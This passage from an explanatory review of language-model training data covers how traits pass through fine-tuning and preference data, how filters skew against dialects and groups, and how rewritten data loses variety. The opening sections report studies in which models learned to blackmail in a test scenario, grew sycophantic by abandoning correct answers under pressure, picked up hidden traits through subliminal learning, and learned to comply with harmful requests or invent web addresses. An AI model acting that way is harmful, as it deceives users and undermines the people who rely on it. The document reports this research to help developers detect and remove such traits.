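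The researchers then looked for the answers that caused each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and the original answers for the rest was enough to produce the trait. Using the original answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, date confusion hardly changed. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

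Gemini's answers to the date prompts and its answers to all the other prompts could therefore both produce date confusion, so deleting one set leaves the other in place. Replacing the answers to the date prompts does more, because it gives the model examples of treating a date normally. Similarly, revising unsafe answers in Llama 3's fine-tuning data worked better than deleting them.

The fine-tuned Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its good behaviour in the blackmail test may only show that it was a weaker model. Gemini 3 Flash trained on the original answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than versions trained on other answers, and was the least likely to take it. Its lower blackmail rate therefore seems to be a real change in behaviour.

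Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for why filtering fails. The table gives the evidence for and against each.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them | Fits the failure of deletion, but the experiments don't test it directly |
| Subliminal learning, in which unrelated data carries the trait | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting parameters |
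| Fine-tuning brings out a "Gemini" character that the model learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers from all its fine-tuning answers what sort of assistant it is, and the trait fits that character | Mild support, because date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers |
| The fine-tuning prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
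| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, because changing only the answers removed them |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, and no fine-tuning data would remove it | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, for the same reason |

For date confusion and blackmail, this leaves mild examples and an inferred character as the main possible explanations. They are hard to tell apart because an answer that is slightly too sceptical about a date is both a mild example of date confusion and a clue to the assistant's character. A trait that grows smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers would fit either explanation.

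Blackmail was also much easier to transfer than date confusion. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, was enough to increase blackmail. The prompts came from a safety dataset, and one of the models had refused to answer them. Google DeepMind still doesn't know which features of these answers cause the trait.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the extreme case, because the training data has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software deletes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without receiving the instruction about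 cats. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before this training.

A filter that looks for text about cats could not prevent this, because the training data contains no such text. One hypothesis is that a model's parameters tie unrelated words and numbers together, so training that makes certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. In earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite, the effect disappeared when training ignored the numbers on which the teacher's prediction differed from the student's. Ignoring those numbers is a kind of filtering, but it requires the developer to know what the teacher would have written without its instruction.

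The usual account of subliminal learning is that teacher and student must start from the same model, because otherwise the link between certain numbers and cats in the teacher's parameters would not exist in the student's. Gemini 3 Flash picked up traits from a teacher with a different starting point, so Google DeepMind thinks something other than subliminal learning explains its results. Choosing an unrelated teacher may therefore prevent subliminal learning, but it won't prevent every transfer of traits.

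Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open-weight models. It depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, a setting that controls how many independent changes the added parameters can make. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher model had a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA.

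The effect also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. The 50.4% came from a student tested with the same default instructions it had trained with. Without those instructions, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. When training and testing both used certain other instructions, the rate exceeded 95%.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which fits their open-weight models. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies. Traits deliberately planted in training data can also survive filtering.

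### A trait spread across a whole dataset

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train models on preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that this stage can make a model sycophantic even when a reader would notice no sycophancy in the pairs.

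In one experiment, models were asked multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then challenged with messages such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time afterwards. The DPO dataset had about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only 11 pairs showed a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of them. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Judging by these figures, the data should have taught the model to disagree when the user was wrong.

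Blank and colleagues traced the trait to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the better answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse one. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often. DPO trains the student on the difference between its two teachers, so Blank and colleagues predicted the student's sycophancy from:

ln(rate of the preferred teacher / rate of the rejected teacher)

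This quantity is zero when the teachers are equally sycophantic and positive when the preferred teacher is more sycophantic. For the two Qwen models, it is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. Across training runs with different pairs of teachers, it explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates of sycophancy. A student trained only on pairs from the two Qwen models gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

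They then used an attribution method that had worked for another trait to identify the responsible pairs and delete them. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. In a separate test, about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model.

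Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers that are similarly sycophantic, for example by drawing the answers from a large pool of models. When they trained only on pairs made in roughly that way, sycophancy increased less than half as much. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one form of sycophancy, but the label swap is strong evidence that the teachers caused the increase.

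### When attribution finds the cause

The attribution method that failed for sycophancy comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire's researchers noticed that DPO had made OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. They compared the activations for the model's new answers with those for its old refusals, then looked for preference pairs whose two answers differed in a similar way.

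Deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63% without harming general performance. Swapping the better and worse labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty models had written the dataset's answers, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

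Here a person reading the highest-scoring pairs could have seen the cause, because the preferred answer complied with an improper request and the rejected one declined. Deleting 8% of the pairs still left more than a third of the harmful answers. Changing the labels or the teachers worked better, as it did for sycophancy.

The method is also fairly cheap. Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. The judge removed less of the behaviour, although it did better when the researchers deleted only a small number of pairs.

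*Concept Influence* (2026) reports another success with a related method, which was used to select the safest 5% of a fine-tuning dataset. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data and scored substantially lower on a measure of "evil" behaviour. Rosser and Lee tried much smaller cuts, and it may be easier to pick a small safe set than to find every harmful example in a large one.

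### Inspecting preference data before training

All these methods start with a trait that someone has already noticed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, tries to find unwanted traits before training. The method passes each preference pair through the model and breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. If a concept is more active for preferred answers than for rejected ones, the method predicts that training will strengthen it. Goodfire reports that its predictions explain about 90% of the variation in what models learned (an R² of 0.9).

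Most of Goodfire's examples come from the Olmo preference dataset that Blank and colleagues studied. Goodfire found a group of pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request because the user had presented it as fiction. Training on the unmodified dataset improved general performance but made models easier to misuse. Goodfire got a similar improvement without the loss of safety by making targeted changes to the data or the training.

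Another group of examples taught models to give web addresses when users asked for help with sensitive subjects. The addresses looked useful, but almost all were invented. The inspection also turned up a group of comic stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. The main advantage of inspecting the data first is that it can reveal behaviors no developer would think to test for.

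To test the method on a trait with a known cause, Goodfire added goblins to some of the training responses. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, including answers on unrelated subjects. The method found the cause, and the changes it suggested removed the effect. As in Rosser and Lee's control, the trait had one clear source, so this case was easier than most real ones.

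Goodfire could not fully fix every problem it found. Its changes only partly reduced invented web addresses and a habit of praising users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. Goodfire suggests rewriting some of the data or using other kinds of training for such cases. Independent tests would be useful because Goodfire sells a product based on these methods.

The sycophancy results depend heavily on the test. Goodfire expected the dataset to make models more sycophantic overall, but found almost no change in its general tests, except on questions about physics. Blank and colleagues found a large increase with the same dataset when they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Goodfire worked mostly with Llama models rather than Olmo 3, which may explain part of the difference. But a model can also give in to users more often without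 praising them more, so a developer who ran only the general tests could have missed the problem.

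## Biases and lost variety in edited data

A filter can remove far more of one group's writing than another's, even if each decision is defensible on its own. A rewriter can produce thousands of good pages that all sound alike. Neither problem is visible in a single document, so researchers have to examine the whole dataset.

### Whose text the filters remove

Early evidence comes from C4, whose developers deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They used a program trained on tweets and census data to guess which variety of English each page was in. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% were largely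 sexual. The rest included pages about medicine, law and politics.

Filters trained to recognise good writing can also favour certain topics, styles and social backgrounds. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The filter gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and popular news articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not correspond to ratings of how factual different news sources are.

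Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 more recent filters in *Data Caricatures*, and 13 gave lower scores to web pages in African American Language than to pages in the English associated with white Americans. About 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb were in the dialect, compared with 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. Even a fair filter for educational value would cause some of that drop if people rarely write lessons in the dialect.

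The dialect labels are also often wrong. Native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the labelling program's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Keeping more of the labelled text wouldn't necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. The native speakers thought about half of the C4 texts that did have features of the dialect were probably not written by someone who speaks it. Some were companies' social media posts.

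The direction of a filter's skew depends on its purpose. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched web text for the names of people with Wikipedia pages and measured how many mentions each filter removed. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
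|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to popular web articles | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the two harm filters in the table, but the quality filters, which removed far more text overall, removed more mentions of men.

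*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also tested guardrails, which are language models that companies use to block unsafe requests and answers. A developer could use the same models to filter training data. Llama Guard, from Meta, flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 30.1% and 19.4%. These rates cover only sentences that at least one ordinary pretraining filter had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all text about each group a guardrail would remove.

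Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filter flagged in a sample of 500. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the usual rate of false alarms is probably lower.

There is less evidence about political text. All three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, but none of the pretraining filters did. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found an average of about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one across several training datasets. In Olmo 3's data, the ratio was less than 2 to 1 for pretraining and more than 6 to 1 for supervised fine-tuning. These figures describe the finished datasets, so filters may not have caused the imbalance. Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief and religion to future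 work.

Filters can also treat languages unequally. The classifier in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) gives lower scores to text in languages missing from its training data, though it still separates better pages from worse ones within each language. Using one threshold for every language would therefore delete too much text in the unfamiliar ones. *propella-1* (2026) recommends separate thresholds for another reason. It found that the quality of web text, and how commercial it is, vary across the six European languages it compared.

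### How a neutral rubric produces a skew

The FineWeb-Edu rubric does not mention dialect, region or gender. But the model that applies it has to judge coherence and educational value from the wording, and it seems to score text higher for sounding like an encyclopaedia.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model restyle 100,000 FineWeb pages as Wikipedia articles without changing the information. The pages' average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of the pages went from failing the usual threshold of 3 to passing it. Some of these may have deserved to pass, because restyling can make a page easier to follow.

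Part of the problem comes from the labels the classifier was trained on. When people applied the same rubric to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot with restyling, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

A threshold can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in how many pages are kept. Suppose that two groups write equally useful pages, but one group's style earns an average score of 1.5 and the other's earns 1.2. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then 6.7% of the first group's pages reach a threshold of 3, compared with 3.6% of the second group's. A gap of 0.3 points, about the same as the effect of restyling, means that the second group's pages are kept at little more than half the rate of the first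 group's.

Filters can also favor certain subjects and formats. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and measured the mixture that the FineWeb-Edu filter selects. The researchers then picked pages at random in the same proportions, ignoring the filter's scores. A model trained on these pages achieved 84% of the filter's average improvement over unfiltered data. Most of this filter's benefit, at least as measured by standard tests, therefore comes from its choice of subjects and formats. The figure for DCLM's filter was only 35%, so that filter depends more on picking particular pages.

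These preferences can differ between filters for no obvious reason. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that food and dining made up similar shares of unfiltered Romanian and English web text. The Romanian filter increased that share, but the English one reduced it.

Rubrics that sound even more neutral can also have drawbacks. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) scored pages on how closely they were tied to one culture or place. Keeping only the most universal pages, such as those on mathematics and formal science, narrowed models' knowledge of law, social science and regional history.

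### How rewrites become alike

When a language model rewrites many pages with the same prompt, it tends to repeat the same phrases and order of points. In an extreme case, most of Qwen 3's word problems began identically. SmolLM2's 10,000 rewrites had 1,897 different openings. Across the models Niklaus and colleagues compared, more rigid formatting was associated with slightly worse training results (a correlation of −0.29).

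A simple measure of variety is the share of word pairs that are different:

distinct-2 = number of different word pairs / total number of word pairs

The sentences "Descaling a kettle is simple" and "Descaling a shower is simple" each have four word pairs, all different, so each scores 1 by itself. Together they have eight pairs but only six different ones, because "descaling a" and "is simple" appear twice, so the score falls to 6/8, or 0.75. Researchers also measure repetition by compressing the text with ordinary file-compression software, which shrinks repetitive text more.

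Both measures can miss documents that repeat the same idea in new words. The Vendi score instead starts from a table of how similar every pair of documents is in meaning:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by the number of documents, and they summarise how much of the table's content is independent. The result is an effective number of different documents. Two unrelated documents score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2.

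### Why scoring documents one at a time misses this

A quality classifier that scores each document separately can't account for what the rest of the dataset already covers. If a rewriter produces 1,000 clear guides to descaling a kettle, the classifier might give each one a 4 and keep them all, even though the thousandth teaches a model almost nothing new. It might also reject the dataset's only page on repairing a harmonium because that page scores 2.

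Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured how much this matters. They define the value of a group of documents by training a model with and without it:

value of a group = error on reference texts without it − error with it

An alternative that requires less computation is to measure each document's value separately and average the results. Jiao and Xiong built groups of rewritten web pages with nearly identical averages, drawing some groups from a single cluster of similar pages and others from as many as 20 clusters. The groups' true values varied much more than their averages did.

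They then trained a 400-million-parameter model further on groups chosen in different ways. The table shows the average score over eight tests, calculated from the published scores, and the score on the reading test SQuAD.

| How the groups were chosen | Average, groups of 5,120 | SQuAD, groups of 5,120 | Average, groups of 10,240 | SQuAD, groups of 10,240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.9 | 9.7 | 30.8 | 10.5 |
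| By the documents' separate values | 31.2 | 10.3 | 30.5 | 9.7 |
| By the value of the whole group | 32.0 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 9.7 |

Choosing whole groups gave the best average with both group sizes, but with the smaller groups, nearly all of its lead over separate scoring came from SQuAD. With the larger groups, the SQuAD gain disappeared and the lead over random choice was only 0.2 points. The experiment shows convincingly that separate scores miss something about a group, but it is less clear how much a developer would gain by measuring it.

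In another experiment, Jiao and Xiong made 1, 10 or 50 rewrites of each source page. With 1 or 10 rewrites, selection methods that consider how documents relate to each other did better on tests of free-form writing than methods that score documents separately, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier. With 50, one of the methods that consider these relations had to give them three times their usual weight to beat random selection.

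Measuring a group's value directly takes a lot of computing power because it requires training runs. Jiao and Xiong suggest doing so only where a less demanding check shows that the documents would push the model's parameters in very different directions. With enough computing power to measure a fifth of the groups, this method found 75% of the most valuable tenth, compared with 20% when they picked groups at random.

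### Model collapse

Variety can keep shrinking if models repeatedly train on other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later models' output becomes less and less like the original data.

Chance alone is enough to start this. Suppose a dataset has 100 documents: 80 about kettles and one on each of 20 rare subjects. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, which replace the old ones and train the next model. The chance that a particular rare subject is missing from the new set is:

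(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A subject that has disappeared can't come back, because the next model never reads about it.

| Rounds of replacement | Chance that a rare subject survives | Rare subjects left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 1 | 63% | 13 |
| 2 | 47% | 9 |
| 5 | 27% | 5 |
| 10 | 16% | 3 |

Kettles, the common subject, are in no danger of disappearing from the data. The rare subjects together still fill about 20 documents on average, but those documents cover fewer and fewer subjects. Real models make this loss of variety worse, because they also learn imperfectly and usually favour probable text when they write.

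The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. If the 100 original documents stay in the dataset alongside the new ones, every rare subject keeps at least one document. A subject that the first model never wrote about can still be 1 document in 200, which gives it a 39% chance of appearing in the next 100. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, cites results showing that error grows without limit when synthetic data replaces the old data, but not when it is added to the old data.

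The same paper describes an opposing view that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as collapse, since a model can be somewhat worse than one trained only on human text without getting worse every round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that accumulating data can't make models better from one round to the next. Keeping the originals therefore prevents the worst outcome but doesn't by itself make synthetic data useful.

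### How much generated text is safe

Published limits on the share of synthetic text differ widely. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data. Larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as smaller ones for the same loss. Niklaus and colleagues, however, found that every synthetic share from 10% to 90% gave better results than DCLM's web pages, and that shares of 60% to 80% gave the best.

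How the synthetic text was made probably explains much of the difference. Niklaus and colleagues made all of theirs by rephrasing web pages, so the range of subjects still came from people's writing. A page on harmonium repair becomes a tutorial on harmonium repair, even if the model would rarely generate that subject on its own. When a model writes from a fixed prompt without a source page, it also has to generate the subjects, and it will produce common ones most often.

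*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that one round of training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily make a model worse, but that training on newly generated textbook-style text produced some of the patterns associated with model collapse.

Rewriting still gives only partial protection. The rewriter's style spreads across every subject, and rewriters drop details, as they did with the hospital notes. Fifty rewrites of one page are much closer to free generation than one rewrite each of fifty pages. These mixing experiments all cover a single round. If people publish the rewritten text online and the next developer collects and rewrites it again, the "original" pages in that developer's mixture will already have lost some variety.

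### Remedies

Keeping original pages in the training mixture is the best-supported remedy. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the data was original text. With rewritten word problems, the gap was only 0.1. Most of the improvement from adding original text came on tests of everyday common sense, where rewriting tends to lower scores.

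Using several rewriters or varied prompts is an obvious way to avoid a single house style, but this approach has had less direct testing. Using a large pool of models did reduce the sycophancy that a student model inherited from its teachers. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) studies YouTube comments written by several language models. Full pretraining was too expensive, so the study used standard quality filters to judge whether the comments would make good training data. Such filters mostly score documents separately, so they are a poor way to test whether variety helps.

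Reweighting can correct a skew that a developer has measured, as OpenAI did with the pictures for DALL·E 2. *Organize the Web* first set how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then used a quality filter to choose the best pages within each. This raised the average score on nine tests from 54.2 to 56.2 with the FineWeb-Edu filter and from 55.1 to 56.1 with DCLM's. The researchers had tuned the mixture for two of the nine tests, and the largest gain with each filter was on one of those two. The same method could set a minimum amount of text for each language or dialect if the labels were reliable.

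Developers can also give less weight to machine-written text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used a detector to do this, which appeared to prevent collapse over repeated rounds of training. The resulting models did better than ones trained only on human text. The method would be less useful if newer models' writing became too hard to detect.

None of this helps with a skew that nobody has noticed. Dodge and colleagues therefore argue that developers should document the text they exclude as well as the text they keep, and they released versions of C4 with and without the blocklist applied. The public dataset RedPajama-v2 includes filter scores for its pages so that users can choose their own filters, and Deas and colleagues used it to compare how filters treat dialects. But Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models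 and found that most developers now publish neither their filtering code nor its results. A developer shouldn't publish the pages that a weapons filter removes, but could still report how often each filter flags text about different groups, as Stranisci and colleagues recommend for word lists.
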